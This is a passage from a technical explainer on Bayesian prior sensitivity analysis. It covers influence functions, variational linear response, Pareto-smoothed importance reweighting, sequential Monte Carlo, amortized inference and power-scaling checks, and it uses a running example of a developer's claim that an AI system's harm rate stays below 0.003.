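The most damaging point is just above the limit, as in the global analysis. Apart from a constant factor, the influence function is the expression [g(θ) − s] L(θ) from the global argument, with s set to the base value 0.0494 instead of the extreme value. Because s differs, the two versions can peak at different points in other problems.

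The steepest slope in the table is at a harm rate of zero, where contamination helps the claim. A diagnostic that reported only the largest absolute slope would therefore direct the developer to the wrong prior. Gustafson splits the influence function into its positive and negative parts, which gives a local approximation for each end of the range.

A spike at 0.003 is an implausible prior, but the influence function also works for more plausible ones. Suppose q starts at 0.003 and falls off in proportion to the likelihood, so that the harm rate exceeds the limit by 0.001 on average. Averaging I over this q gives a slope of 23.6, half the slope for the spike. With a weight of 1%, this smoother contamination still raises the target quantity to 0.24, so the claim is fragile even without the spike.

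### Where the straight line fails

For Beta(a, 1), the linear predictions for a = 2 and a = 0.5 were both too low, because the exact curve bends upwards over this range and so lies above its tangent line. Below about a = 0.48, the line gives a negative probability. The error at a = 2 is more serious for a safety claim, because it understates the risk under a less favourable prior.

For contamination just above the limit, the linear approximation makes the opposite error, predicting a probability of 0.52 when the exact value is 0.37. Once q has substantial posterior weight, further contamination adds less because the weight cannot exceed 1. The exact change equals the linear change divided by 1 + ε(R − 1), which is 1.49 here. At ε = 0.001 the approximation is close (0.097, compared with an exact value of 0.094), but above 2% it predicts a probability greater than 1. If q predicts the data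 worse than the base prior does, R is below 1 and the approximation understates the change.

The linear prediction is reliable only while εR is well below 1, which is easy to check because R is already part of the slope. At a harm rate of zero, R is 1001, so even 0.1% contamination makes εR about 1, too high for a reliable linear prediction.

Extrapolating the log-odds of the target quantity keeps every prediction between 0 and 1, but the predictions can still be inaccurate. The prediction at a = 0.5 improves to 0.018 (the exact value is 0.014), but the one at a = 2 worsens to 0.285 (the exact value is 0.198), and the prediction for 1% contamination just above the limit is 0.999.

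### Slopes from an approximate posterior

MCMC can take hours on a large model. Variational Bayes is a faster alternative that searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. A common choice is the mean-field family, which treats groups of parameters as independent and therefore sets the covariances between groups to zero. The resulting posterior means are often good, but the variances are typically too small. If we put the zero covariances into the identity, the prior on one parameter would appear to have no effect on the posterior mean of a parameter in another group.

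*Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* avoids this with a method from statistical physics called linear response. Let η be the numbers that specify the approximating distribution. At the best η, the gradient of the objective (the divergence from the posterior) is zero. A small change in the prior shifts the gradient, and η has to move until it is zero again. The slope of a posterior mean is therefore a product of three terms:

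(effect of η on the mean) × (curvature of the objective)⁻¹ × (effect of the prior on the gradient)

The curvature matrix links parameters that the approximating family treats as independent, so the slope can capture the effect of one parameter's prior on another's mean. Because the covariance identity equates these slopes with posterior covariances, they also give better variance estimates than the variational approximation itself. The method requires the variational means to be close to the exact ones and to stay close when the prior changes. The only practical way to check this is to compare them with the results of a slower, more accurate method.

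The largest test used 61,895 clicks on ads from 5,000 advertisers. The model predicts whether a click leads to an outcome such as a purchase, with a separate quality parameter for each advertiser. MCMC took 21,066 seconds, while the variational fit with sensitivities for the main coefficients took 104 seconds. For the average advertiser quality, the standard deviation was 0.016 from the plain variational fit, 0.192 from linear response and 0.223 from MCMC.

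The prior sensitivities from linear response were close to the covariances from MCMC, though slightly larger. The most influential hyperparameter was the precision (one over the variance) of the prior on average advertiser quality. Raising it by one unit would lower the posterior mean of that quality by about 0.39 posterior standard deviations, a strong dependence for such a large data set. Refitting the variational model with a range of precisions showed that the linear prediction stayed reasonably accurate even when the mean moved by more than two standard deviations.

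This is good evidence that the variational means respond almost linearly to that hyperparameter, but weaker evidence that the exact posterior does, because the refits used the same variational approximation. MCMC provides little independent support for this parameter, since its 5,000 draws were equivalent to only about 30 independent draws. The paper calls the MCMC results for this parameter and one other somewhat suspect, and says not to expect linear predictions to work as well in every model.

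### When is a slope steep?

*Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* distinguishes sensitivity from robustness. Sensitivity is the slope of a conclusion with respect to the prior, and its size depends on the unit in which the analyst measures changes to the prior. Judging robustness also requires deciding how large a change in the prior is plausible and how large a change in the conclusion matters.

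Gustafson shows that the rate depends heavily on how the change to the prior is measured. He adds a non-negative curve to the base prior and measures the curve's height relative to the prior's density. If the size of the change is the average relative height, small changes amount to epsilon-contamination. If it is the maximum relative height, they give the density-ratio class. The root-mean-square height is a compromise between the two. In the running example, the target quantity's fastest rates of increase are 47 per unit of average height, 0.047 per unit of maximum height and 1.05 per unit of root-mean-square height. Even the rate of 0.047 can still matter, because one unit of maximum height corresponds to the density-ratio class with factor 2, over which the target quantity reaches 0.094.

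The three measures also behave differently as data accumulate. For the posterior mean of a single parameter, the point where contamination has the most effect is about one posterior standard deviation from the mean. This distance shrinks like 1/√n, but R at that point grows like √n, so the slope approaches a constant. But the exact range over the contamination class shrinks to zero, as Sivaganesan proved in 1988, so the slope becomes a poor guide to it. Under the density-ratio measure, the slope shrinks, but in large samples it no longer depends on whether the data conflict with the prior.

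Gustafson prefers the root-mean-square measure because its slope depends on both the sample size and the prior, although he admits it is harder to interpret. Even this measure fails in models with two or more parameters, because its slope no longer shrinks as the sample size n grows. The contamination slope grows like n^((k − 1)/2) in a model with k parameters.

Measures of the whole posterior's sensitivity can behave even worse. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, examine one based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. The measure equals the highest likelihood divided by the marginal likelihood, and this ratio typically grows like n^(k/2) for n observations and k parameters. In the running example it is n + 1. After a million harmless episodes it would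 be 1,000,001, although the posterior probability that the harm rate exceeds 0.003 would be practically zero.

This happens because total variation ignores how far apart the values of θ are. A point mass at zero and a posterior concentrated near zero are at the maximum distance of 1, because only the point mass gives θ = 0 any probability. Gustafson and Wasserman prove that the growth persists even without point masses, for any class that contains all priors within some small density ratio of the base prior.

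They get better behaviour by allowing only normal distributions as contaminations and using a different distance. In a normal model with a normal prior, the diagnostic then shrinks like 1/n. To interpret a value, they find the sample size that gives the same value in a standard problem where the data agree perfectly with the prior. For example, 100 observations whose average lies four prior standard deviations from the prior mean give 0.313, about the same as two observations in perfect agreement. This scale makes the effect of prior-data conflict easy to see, but it sets no threshold for how many equivalent observations are enough.

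Slopes are easier to use for comparing parts of a prior. *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions* (Moreno, Martinez and Cano, 1996) gives an example where the target is the probability that θ is at most zero. The example has one measurement of 1 (variance 1), a normal prior (mean 0, variance 2) and 20% contamination. The paper divides the prior at its quartiles, keeps each region's probability fixed, and contaminates one region at a time.

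| Contaminated region | Slope | Exact width of the posterior range |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Middle half | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Highest quarter | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Ranking the regions by slope gives the correct order, but the middle half dominates by more than the slopes suggest. The analyst can use this ranking to decide where to ask the expert for more detail. Fixing the probability on each side of zero within the middle half cuts the overall range from 0.14 to 0.08, whereas any amount of further detail about the outer quarters would leave it at 0.14.

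Analysts commonly compare a single slope with the posterior standard deviation. Gustafson justifies this by arguing that disagreement between priors matters little if it is much smaller than the uncertainty that remains under any one of them. The comparison can mislead when a decision depends on a threshold. In the running example, the indicator of whether θ exceeds 0.003 has a posterior standard deviation of 0.217. Changing a from 1 to 1.1 raises the indicator's mean, which is the target quantity, by about 0.01. That is less than 5% of the standard deviation, but it is enough to make the claim fail.

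## How can alternative assumptions be tried without refitting the model?

The direct way to find the effect of a larger change in the prior is to fit the model again. This takes almost no time in the running example, but the advertising model described earlier took 21,066 seconds of MCMC, so fitting it under 200 priors one after another would take 49 days. Bornn, Doucet and Gottardo (2010) say in *An efficient computational approach for prior sensitivity analysis and cross-validation* that this computational burden is why statisticians rarely analyse prior sensitivity. The alternatives either reuse the draws from one fit or do most of the computation in advance.

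### Reweighting the draws

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution using draws from another. Suppose an analyst has S posterior draws θ₁, …, θ_S under the base prior π₀ and wants the result under a new prior π₁. Each draw should count in proportion to its density under the new posterior divided by its density under the base posterior. Both densities contain the same likelihood L(θ), which cancels:

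weight w(θ) = π₁(θ) L(θ) ÷ (π₀(θ) L(θ)) = π₁(θ) ÷ π₀(θ)

The new posterior expectation of g(θ) is then approximately

Σ w(θₛ) g(θₛ) ÷ Σ w(θₛ)

Dividing by the total weight makes the estimate self-normalized, so the analyst doesn't need the normalizing constants of the two posteriors.

Suppose we have five draws from the base posterior of the running example, and the new prior is Beta(2, 1). The new prior has density 2θ and the uniform base prior has density 1, so each draw has weight 2θ.

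| Draw θ | Weight 2θ | Share of total weight | Share × θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.08 | 0.000032 |
| 0.0007 | 0.0014 | 0.14 | 0.000098 |
| 0.0012 | 0.0024 | 0.24 | 0.000288 |
| 0.0026 | 0.0052 | 0.52 | 0.001352 |
| Total | 0.0100 | 1.00 | 0.001772 |

The plain mean of the draws is 0.0010, and the reweighted mean is 0.0018. The exact posterior mean under Beta(2, 1) is 0.0020, so even five draws give a reasonable answer. But one draw now has more than half the weight. The effective sample size, a common measure of how much this uneven weighting reduces the useful number of draws, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Here it is 2.8, compared with 5 if all the draws had equal weight.

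With 4,000 independent draws, the effective sample size would be about 2,000, and the estimate of P(θ > 0.003) would have a standard error of 0.012. That is accurate enough to show that the claim fails under Beta(2, 1), where the exact probability is 0.198.

If the analyst changes the likelihood instead, the priors cancel and the weight is the new likelihood divided by the old one. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) applies this to models built on differential equations. The analyst runs MCMC with a fast, rough solver, then reweights the draws to the likelihood from a slower, more accurate one. This requires the slower solver once per draw, whereas MCMC typically evaluates the likelihood many times for each draw.

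*Prior Sensitivity Analysis without Model Re-fit* (2024) estimates the distance between the old and new posteriors without refitting the model. One of its measures, the Hellinger distance, ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is 0.34 between the posteriors under the uniform prior and the Beta(2, 1) prior. The distance measures how much the posterior changes, but the developer still has to calculate the target quantity to know whether the claim fails.

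### When a few draws carry all the weight

Reweighting cannot add draws in regions that the original sample missed. Under Beta(10, 1), which adds nine imagined harmful episodes to the uniform prior, the posterior mean is about 0.01. Only 0.004% of the base posterior lies above 0.01, so a sample of 4,000 draws usually has none there. One effective draw from the new posterior takes about 45,000 base draws on average.

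Changing many priors at once has a similar effect, because the weights multiply. If a developer tests ten systems separately and changes all ten priors from uniform to Beta(2, 1), the effective sample size halves ten times, from 4,000 to about 4. This loss matters when the conclusion depends on all ten harm rates together.

Weights can also have infinite variance. The density of Beta(0.5, 0.5) grows like 1/√θ near zero, so a draw very close to zero can outweigh thousands of others. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry found in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) that, in a comparable case with two exponential distributions, plain importance sampling estimates still made large jumps after 100,000 draws.

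Their remedy fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights, which are the top 189 when there are 4,000 draws. It then replaces those weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. This reduces the influence of any single extreme draw but adds a small bias. The fitted shape parameter k is also a diagnostic, because a larger k means a heavier tail. The fitted distribution has infinite variance once k reaches 0.5 and an infinite mean once k reaches 1.

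In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) consider the smoothed estimates reliable up to k = 0.7 when there are more than about 2,000 draws. Their rough guide to the number of draws needed is 10^(1/(1 − k)). At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws, rather than the usual four times as many.

In the running example, when the new prior is Beta(a, 1) with a below 1, the tail of the weights has k equal to exactly 1 − a.

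| New prior | k | Draws needed (rough guide) |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 100 |
| Beta(0.3, 1) | 0.7 | about 2,200 |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | 0.9 | 10 billion |

An analyst with 4,000 draws can therefore reweight from the uniform prior to Beta(0.3, 1), but should refit for Beta(0.1, 1).

An upper limit on the weights does not prevent failure in models with many parameters. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues took 10,000 draws from a distribution with heavier tails than the target, which ensures that the weights have an upper limit. With 128 parameters, only a few draws had non-negligible weight. The estimated k was high even though the variance of the weights was finite.

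### Moving the draws

If k is too high, the analyst can move the existing draws towards the new posterior. In *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling*, Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2019) do this by moment matching. The method first shifts all the draws so that their unweighted mean equals their weighted mean. It then recalculates the weights and k, and keeps the shift only if k has fallen. When shifting no longer helps, it rescales the draws to match the weighted variances, then matches the correlations as well. It stops once k is below 0.7, or reports failure if no step helps.

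The likelihood no longer cancels, because the draws have moved. Each attempted move therefore requires evaluating the prior and the likelihood at every moved draw, which takes more computation than simple reweighting but usually far less than a new MCMC run. Kallioinen and colleagues use moment matching as a backup when Pareto smoothing fails, and *Efficient prior and likelihood sensitivity checks* describes priorsense, an R package that includes both.

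Moment matching cannot add a second peak or change the thickness of the tails. Its results also depend on the scale on which the parameter is expressed. For example, shifting θ itself to move from the uniform prior to Beta(2, 1) would raise every draw by about 0.001, leaving no draws in a region with 26% of the new posterior probability. Shifting log θ avoids this problem. If the original weights are very uneven, the weighted means and variances are too noisy to use.

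Sequential Monte Carlo breaks a large change into small steps. The analyst defines a path from the old prior to the new one and reweights the draws at each step. When the weights become uneven, the algorithm copies draws with large weights and drops those with small ones. A few MCMC steps then spread the copies out. In the running example, the path from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(10, 1) could raise a by 1 at a time. The first step keeps half the effective sample size and the last keeps 90%, whereas a direct jump would leave almost none of it.

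The MCMC steps make this take more computation than reweighting, but one run gives results for every prior on the path. Bornn and colleagues use it to plot how regression estimates change as the prior shrinks them further towards zero, and to examine how the choice among regression models depends on one tuning parameter of the prior. Buta and Doss (2011), in *Computational Approaches for Empirical Bayes Methods and Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis*, also study how to estimate a posterior expectation across a continuous family of priors. One option is to run MCMC under several priors spread across the family and reweight the combined draws, so that every prior in the family is close to at least one of the priors used for sampling.

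### Training a neural network in advance

Amortized inference does most of the computation before the analysis. A program simulates many data sets with known parameter values, and a neural network learns to produce an approximate posterior from each data set. Normally this training covers one prior and one likelihood. *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues, 2023) varies both during training and gives the network a description of the pair used to simulate each data set. The analyst can then use the trained network to approximate the posterior for the real data under any prior or likelihood from the training range. This also works when the likelihood has no usable formula, as long as a program can simulate from it.

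Their first test used a model of the early COVID-19 outbreak. They compared one network trained across many priors with a separate network trained for each prior, and extrapolated the total time each approach would take for 1,000 priors.

| Simulated data sets | 1,000 priors, separate networks | 1,000 priors, one network | Mean absolute error, separate | Mean absolute error, one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
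| 4,096 | 1,876 min | 22 min | 5.63 | 5.69 |
| 16,384 | 5,557 min | 26 min | 5.42 | 5.53 |
| 65,536 | 20,721 min | 41 min | 5.37 | 5.44 |

After training, each additional prior takes about 1.2 seconds. The shared network's error is 1% to 2% higher, but Elsemüller and colleagues measured both errors only under the base prior, so these figures do not show how accurate the network is under the alternative priors used in a sensitivity analysis. The time savings would also be smaller for a model that MCMC can fit in seconds.

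In a second test, the network predicted when global warming will reach 1.5°C. The forecast depended on the choice of climate model, but hardly on the emission scenario or the prior.

In the third test, on models of human decision-making, Elsemüller and colleagues combined 81 versions of a prior, 100 resampled data sets and 20 separately trained networks, giving 162,000 approximate results. Changing the prior or resampling the data made little difference. But the networks gave substantially different results on the real data, despite near-perfect results on simulated data. The researchers treat this as a sign that the real data differ from anything in the simulations. An analyst with a single network would have missed the variation between networks, and could have taken the stable results across priors as evidence that the conclusion was robust.

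More recent work lets one network handle a wider range of problems. Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper on density-ratio classes combines amortized inference with bounds over whole classes of priors. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) train a single network for models with different priors, likelihoods and numbers of parameters. They report competitive accuracy with much less computation per problem than a standard MCMC algorithm.

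Ko and Domke's network approximates the posterior with a normal distribution, which is risky for tail probabilities. In the running example, the exact value of P(θ > 0.003) is 0.049. A normal distribution with the posterior's exact mean and standard deviation gives 0.022, while matching the mean and standard deviation of log θ instead gives 0.096. The claim therefore passes comfortably on the θ scale but fails on the log scale. Ko and Domke offer importance sampling as an optional correction.

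### Matching the method to the change

| Change in assumptions | Suitable method | Computation for each change |
|---|---|---|
| Small change to one or a few priors | Reweighting with Pareto smoothing | New prior density at each draw |
| Moderate change, k above 0.7 | Moment matching | Prior and likelihood at each moved draw |
| Large change, or results along a whole path | Sequential Monte Carlo | Some MCMC steps at each stage |
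| Hundreds of large changes to the prior, likelihood or data | Amortized inference | About a second in the COVID-19 test, after training |
| A few large changes | Refitting | One full fit |

Refitting under one or two of the alternatives is also a good check on any of the faster methods.

### Why rare events are the hardest case

The developer's estimate of P(θ > 0.003) depends on the draws above 0.003, about 200 of the 4,000. If the test had run for 3,000 harmless episodes instead of 1,000, this probability would be 0.00012 under the uniform prior, and a sample of 4,000 draws would have a 62% chance of containing none above 0.003. With no such draws, the reweighted estimate would be zero under every alternative prior, although the exact value under Beta(2, 1) is 0.0012.

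The k statistic does not detect this, because the weights themselves are well behaved. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues sometimes calculate a second k from the weights multiplied by g(θ). Where g can be zero, the 2015 paper uses √(1 + g²) as the multiplier instead. But if g only takes the values 0 and 1, this factor is 1 or about 1.41, so it barely changes the tail of the weights.

The same problem can hide the effect of a damaging prior. In the 1,000-episode test, mixing the uniform prior with a 1% weight on harm rates between 0.003 and 0.00301 raises the exact target quantity from 0.049 to 0.37. About one sample in seven has no draws in that range, so all its weights are equal and the estimate stays near 0.05. The estimate is about 0.24 with one draw in the range and about 0.53 with four.

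A full refit doesn't necessarily solve this, since draws from the correct posterior also rarely reach the tail. Paananen and colleagues show this with 29 ordinary observations and one outlier. They fit a model to the 29 and estimate how probable the outlier is under it, which depends mostly on the posterior's tails. As they move the outlier further away, even estimates from draws taken directly from that posterior become more biased.

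For self-normalized importance sampling, the ideal distribution to draw from has a density proportional to the posterior density times |g(θ) − E[g]|. When the target is a probability, this puts half of the draws on each side of the limit. After 3,000 harmless episodes, the standard error from 4,000 draws would fall from 144% of the target quantity to about 3%. Paananen and colleagues approximate this distribution by adapting one set of draws to the posterior and another to the region where g is large. Their method needs some initial draws in that region, which sequential Monte Carlo can supply by raising the limit in stages, for example from 0.001 to 0.002 and then to 0.003.

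Amortized inference has the same difficulty during training. Under the uniform prior, only one simulated test in 1,001 has no harmful episodes, so about 16 of 16,384 simulated tests would match the developer's actual result. On average, fewer than one of those 16 would have a harm rate above 0.003. The network can also learn from tests with one or two harmful episodes, but a developer who needs an accurate tail probability should simulate many more tests with harm rates near the limit and correct for the oversampling.

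## What does raising the prior or the likelihood to a power reveal?

Reweighting makes alternative priors cheap to try, but someone still has to think of them, one parameter at a time. Power-scaling replaces the list of alternatives with a single number. It raises either the prior or the likelihood to a power α near 1 and leaves the other as it was:

prior(θ)^α × likelihood(θ)  or  prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^α

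Raising the prior or likelihood to a power below 1 flattens it, which weakens its influence on the posterior, and a power above 1 sharpens it. For independent observations, squaring the likelihood has the same effect as recording every observation twice. Kallioinen and colleagues built an automatic check based on this idea that requires only one fitted model. They intend it mainly to catch unintentionally poor priors, such as software defaults that don't suit the data.

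### The same opinion, held more or less firmly

Several common priors keep their form when an analyst raises them to a power.

| Prior | After raising it to the power α |
|---|---|
| Normal, mean μ, standard deviation σ | Normal, mean μ, standard deviation σ/√α |
| Exponential, rate λ | Exponential, rate αλ |
| Beta(a, b) | Beta(α(a − 1) + 1, α(b − 1) + 1) |
| Gamma, shape a, rate b | Gamma, shape α(a − 1) + 1, rate αb |

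For a normal distribution, the log density is −(θ − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Raising the density to the power α multiplies the log density by α, which has the same effect as dividing σ² by α. A power of 2 therefore shrinks the standard deviation to 71% of its original value.

Raising a density to a positive power never changes which of two values has the higher density, so every peak stays where it was, whatever the distribution's family. Power-scaling therefore represents holding the same opinion more or less firmly.

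The analyst estimates the new posterior by reweighting the existing draws. If the prior or likelihood p is raised to the power α, each draw θ gets the weight p(θ)^(α − 1). These weights are nearly equal when α is close to 1. When the likelihood in the running example is raised to a power below 1, the tail statistic k for the weights is almost exactly 1 − α, so reweighting is reliable down to about α = 0.3.

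### A slope and a distance

For a particular posterior expectation, the natural measure is a derivative. Kallioinen and colleagues differentiate with respect to log₂(α), so that doubling the power and halving it both count as one unit. The covariance identity for local sensitivity then gives, at α = 1,

slope = ln 2 × Cov(g(θ), log p(θ))

In the running example, the log-likelihood is 1000 log(1 − θ). The slope of P(θ > 0.003) with respect to the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood's power is −0.103.

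An automatic check can't know which expectation matters, so it measures how far the whole posterior of each parameter moves. Let P(θ) be the cumulative distribution function of the base posterior, meaning the probability that the parameter is at most θ. Let Q(θ) be the same function after power-scaling, and M(θ) the average of the two. The cumulative Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of

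∫ [P log₂(P/M) + Q log₂(Q/M)] dθ ÷ ∫ (P + Q) dθ

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and never exceeds 1. Kallioinen and colleagues chose it partly because the cumulative functions can be computed directly from sorted, weighted draws, whereas many other distances first require a smoothed density estimate. The formula can give different values for θ and −θ, so they use the larger one.

The diagnostic is the rate at which this distance grows. The analyst computes the distance for α = 1.01 and α = 1/1.01, averages the two results and divides by log₂(1.01), about 0.0144. Because the diagnostic is a rate, it can exceed 1 even though the distance cannot.

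Kallioinen and colleagues consider a value of 0.05 or more a reasonable sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal posterior, this means changing α by a factor of two moves the mean by more than about 0.3 standard deviations, or changes the standard deviation by more than about 30%. They let the analyst adapt the threshold to what counts as a meaningful change. This threshold is unrelated to the 0.05 in the developer's claim.

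### Reading the two values together

The check produces one value for the prior and one for the likelihood.

| Prior value | Likelihood value | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | At least 0.05 | The data dominate, as expected |
| At least 0.05 | At least 0.05 | Possible prior-data conflict |
| At least 0.05 | Below 0.05 | Weak likelihood, or a very strong prior |

Sensitivity to the likelihood alone is not a problem, because more data should change a posterior. If the sensitivities to the prior and the likelihood are both below 0.05, Kallioinen and colleagues expect that problems in fitting the model will show something is wrong before the sensitivity check does.

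Suppose a normal prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5, and a normal likelihood is centred on 5 with standard deviation 1. The posterior mean is 4.31. Doubling the prior's power moves it to 3.79, and doubling the likelihood's power moves it to 4.63. These shifts in opposite directions show that the prior and likelihood conflict, and that neither is strong enough to make the other irrelevant. If the prior standard deviation is 10 instead, the posterior mean starts at 4.95, and the same changes move it only to 4.90 and 4.98.

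Kallioinen and colleagues tested these readings in two simulations. In the first, they generated 1,000 data sets of 25 yes-or-no outcomes with two predictors and fitted a correct logistic regression to each. In some data sets, the predictors happened to separate the yes and no outcomes perfectly, which statisticians call complete separation. The prior value was high when the data were separable or would have become separable if a few observations were removed, and low when they were far from separable. An unlucky sample can therefore trigger the warning even when the model is correct.

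The second simulation deliberately created conflict between the prior and the data. Four predictors each had a true coefficient of 0.25, and every coefficient had a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Dividing two of the predictors by a number c multiplies their true coefficients by c, so they reach 2 when c = 8. Across 100 data sets of 25 observations, the prior sensitivity values for those two coefficients rose with c, while those for the other two hardly changed. The likelihood sensitivity values for the rescaled coefficients began to fall at c = 4.

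That fall occurs because rescaling also makes the coefficients harder to estimate, with a standard error of roughly 0.2c. At c = 4 this is about 0.8, close to the prior's standard deviation, so the prior is starting to dominate. As rescaling increases the conflict between the prior and the likelihood, the warning can therefore change from one of conflict to one of a weak likelihood.

### Two regressions: body fat and banknotes

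Kallioinen and colleagues then applied the check to real data. Measuring body fat percentage normally requires weighing a person under water, so one model predicts it from thirteen easier measurements, such as age, weight and wrist circumference. They gave every coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prior didn't seem unreasonable in preliminary checks, and the posterior looked unremarkable.

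The wrist coefficient nevertheless had a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09. No other parameter had a prior sensitivity above 0.03. Strengthening the prior moved the wrist coefficient towards zero, and strengthening the likelihood moved it away, which is the pattern expected when the prior and likelihood conflict.

The cause was the scale of the measurements. Wrist circumference has a variance of 0.83, compared with 102.65 for abdomen circumference. A predictor that varies so little needs a large coefficient to have a noticeable effect, and the prior made large coefficients improbable. Kallioinen and colleagues replaced it with priors whose standard deviations were 2.5 times the ratio of the standard deviation of body fat to that of the predictor. The posterior mean of the wrist coefficient moved from −1.45 to −1.86, and its prior sensitivity value dropped to 0.00.

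ArviZ's *Prior and likelihood sensitivity checks*, a Python library's user guide, repeats this analysis and reports 0.11 and 0.16 for the wrist coefficient under the original prior. The diagnosis is the same, but the likelihood value is almost twice that in the original analysis, so small differences between values deserve little attention.

The banknote case illustrates a weak likelihood. A logistic regression classifies 100 genuine and 100 counterfeit Swiss banknotes using six measurements of each. All six coefficients had prior sensitivity values between 0.07 and 0.25, and four had likelihood sensitivity values below 0.05. A separate test confirmed complete separation, meaning that some weighted combination of the measurements distinguishes the two groups without error. Scaling up the coefficients in that combination always improves the fit, so only the prior keeps them finite. Kallioinen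 and colleagues conclude that the prior sensitivity will remain whatever prior the analyst chooses.

The other two coefficients, for the bottom and diagonal measurements, had likelihood values of 0.11 and 0.05, which suggest a conflict according to the table of readings. Separation is probably the cause here too, so the readings are best treated as a starting point for investigation.

### Checking predictions as well as parameters

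Some parameters have little meaning on their own. For example, a Gaussian process is a prior over curves, governed by a length-scale (how quickly the curve can change) and a marginal standard deviation (how far it ranges). Data often constrain only a combination of these two, so each can stay sensitive to its prior even when the data determine the curve well.

Kallioinen and colleagues fitted such a model to 133 measurements of head acceleration in a simulated motorcycle crash. One process describes the average acceleration over time and another describes the noise around it. Predictions around 20 milliseconds after impact were sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood, and their intervals widened when the prior was strengthened and narrowed when the likelihood was. Doubling the width of the prior on the first process's standard deviation, from 0.05 to 0.1, removed the visible conflict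 between prior and likelihood in the predictions.

| Parameter | Prior value, before | Likelihood value, before | Prior value, after | Likelihood value, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-scale, average | 0.52 | 1.62 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Standard deviation, average | 0.92 | 2.09 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Length-scale, noise | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation, noise | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

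All four parameters stayed above the threshold after the change, and one prior value nearly doubled. An analyst who looked only at this table would think the model still had a problem, even though its predictions no longer depended noticeably on the prior.

Kallioinen and colleagues used predictions to find where a prior mattered in a published model of COVID-19 deaths in 14 European countries. They scaled three of the model's priors separately. One governs κ, which determines how far each country's initial reproduction number (the average number of people each case infects) can differ from 3.28. They then measured how sensitive the expected number of deaths on each of 100 days was to each prior.

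The predictions were clearly sensitive to the prior on κ, and somewhat sensitive to a prior that affects the number of early infections. The effect was largest between days 30 and 70, shortly after the first major government interventions, and was particularly strong for Germany. On day 50 in Germany, strengthening the prior and strengthening the likelihood moved expected deaths in opposite directions. Readers of the forecasts need to know which countries and dates the prior affected, and a single diagnostic value for κ could not have shown this.

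### No warning for a fragile claim

The running example shows a serious gap in the method. The uniform density on 0 to 1 equals 1 everywhere, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the prior sensitivity value is zero. Yet 1% contamination of the prior just above 0.003 makes the claim fail.

ArviZ states that power-scaling does not affect Beta(1, 1), and calls this a minor restriction because a uniform prior is hardly ever useful. That may be true of regression coefficients, but uniform priors on failure rates are common in safety work. *priorsense*, the R package manual by Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2026), requires log-prior values that vary across the draws, so the check cannot be run on a model whose only prior is uniform. It can be run on a larger model in which the harm rate has a uniform prior and another parameter has a non-uniform one. If the two parameters are independent,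 the harm rate's prior-sensitivity value will be practically zero, and nothing in the output will show that the check never altered its prior.

The result also depends on how the developer writes the model. A uniform prior on θ is equivalent to a logistic prior on the log-odds of harm. Raising that logistic density to the power α and converting back to θ gives Beta(α, α), which is no longer uniform. The developer's beliefs are the same in both versions, but only the second triggers a warning.

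| Prior on the harm rate | Prior value | Likelihood value | P(θ > 0.003) at half, full and double prior power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, written for θ | 0 | 0.42 | 0.049, 0.049, 0.049 |
| Uniform, written for the log-odds | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.014, 0.049, 0.197 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.029, 0.014, no proper posterior |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.011, 0.002, 0.0001 |

The last two rows show false alarms. Beta(0.5, 0.5) gets a conflict warning, although the claim passes at every power below 2. Beta(1, 999) has a mean of 0.001 and predicts 1,000 harmless episodes with a probability of 50%, so it agrees with the data. It still exceeds both thresholds because the prior contains about as much information as the test. Strengthening either the prior or the likelihood lowers the estimated harm rate, whereas in a real conflict one would raise it and the other would lower it. An analyst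 who sees a conflict warning should plot the posterior mean against α before concluding that the prior and data conflict.

Kallioinen and colleagues mention a similar case, in which earlier research suggests a rate of about 1 in 1,000, and there are no events in 100 new observations. If Beta(1, 999) represents the earlier research, the prior value is 0.38 and the likelihood value is 0.04. In this case, the table's interpretation of a weak likelihood is correct.

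Scaling the likelihood tells the developer much more about the claim.

| Power of the likelihood | Equivalent number of harmless episodes | P(θ > 0.003) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.222 |
| 0.8 | 800 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.049 |
| 1.25 | 1,250 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.0024 |

The first row reproduces the result for ten near-copies of each of 100 situations. The claim fails once the power drops below about 0.996, so the test has to provide as much information as at least 996 independent episodes. If even a few of the 1,000 episodes duplicate others, the developer can no longer make the claim under a uniform prior. Under the usual reading, the likelihood value of 0.42 only confirms that the data are informative, so the developer has to look at the target quantity itself to see the problem.

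### Changes that no power can make

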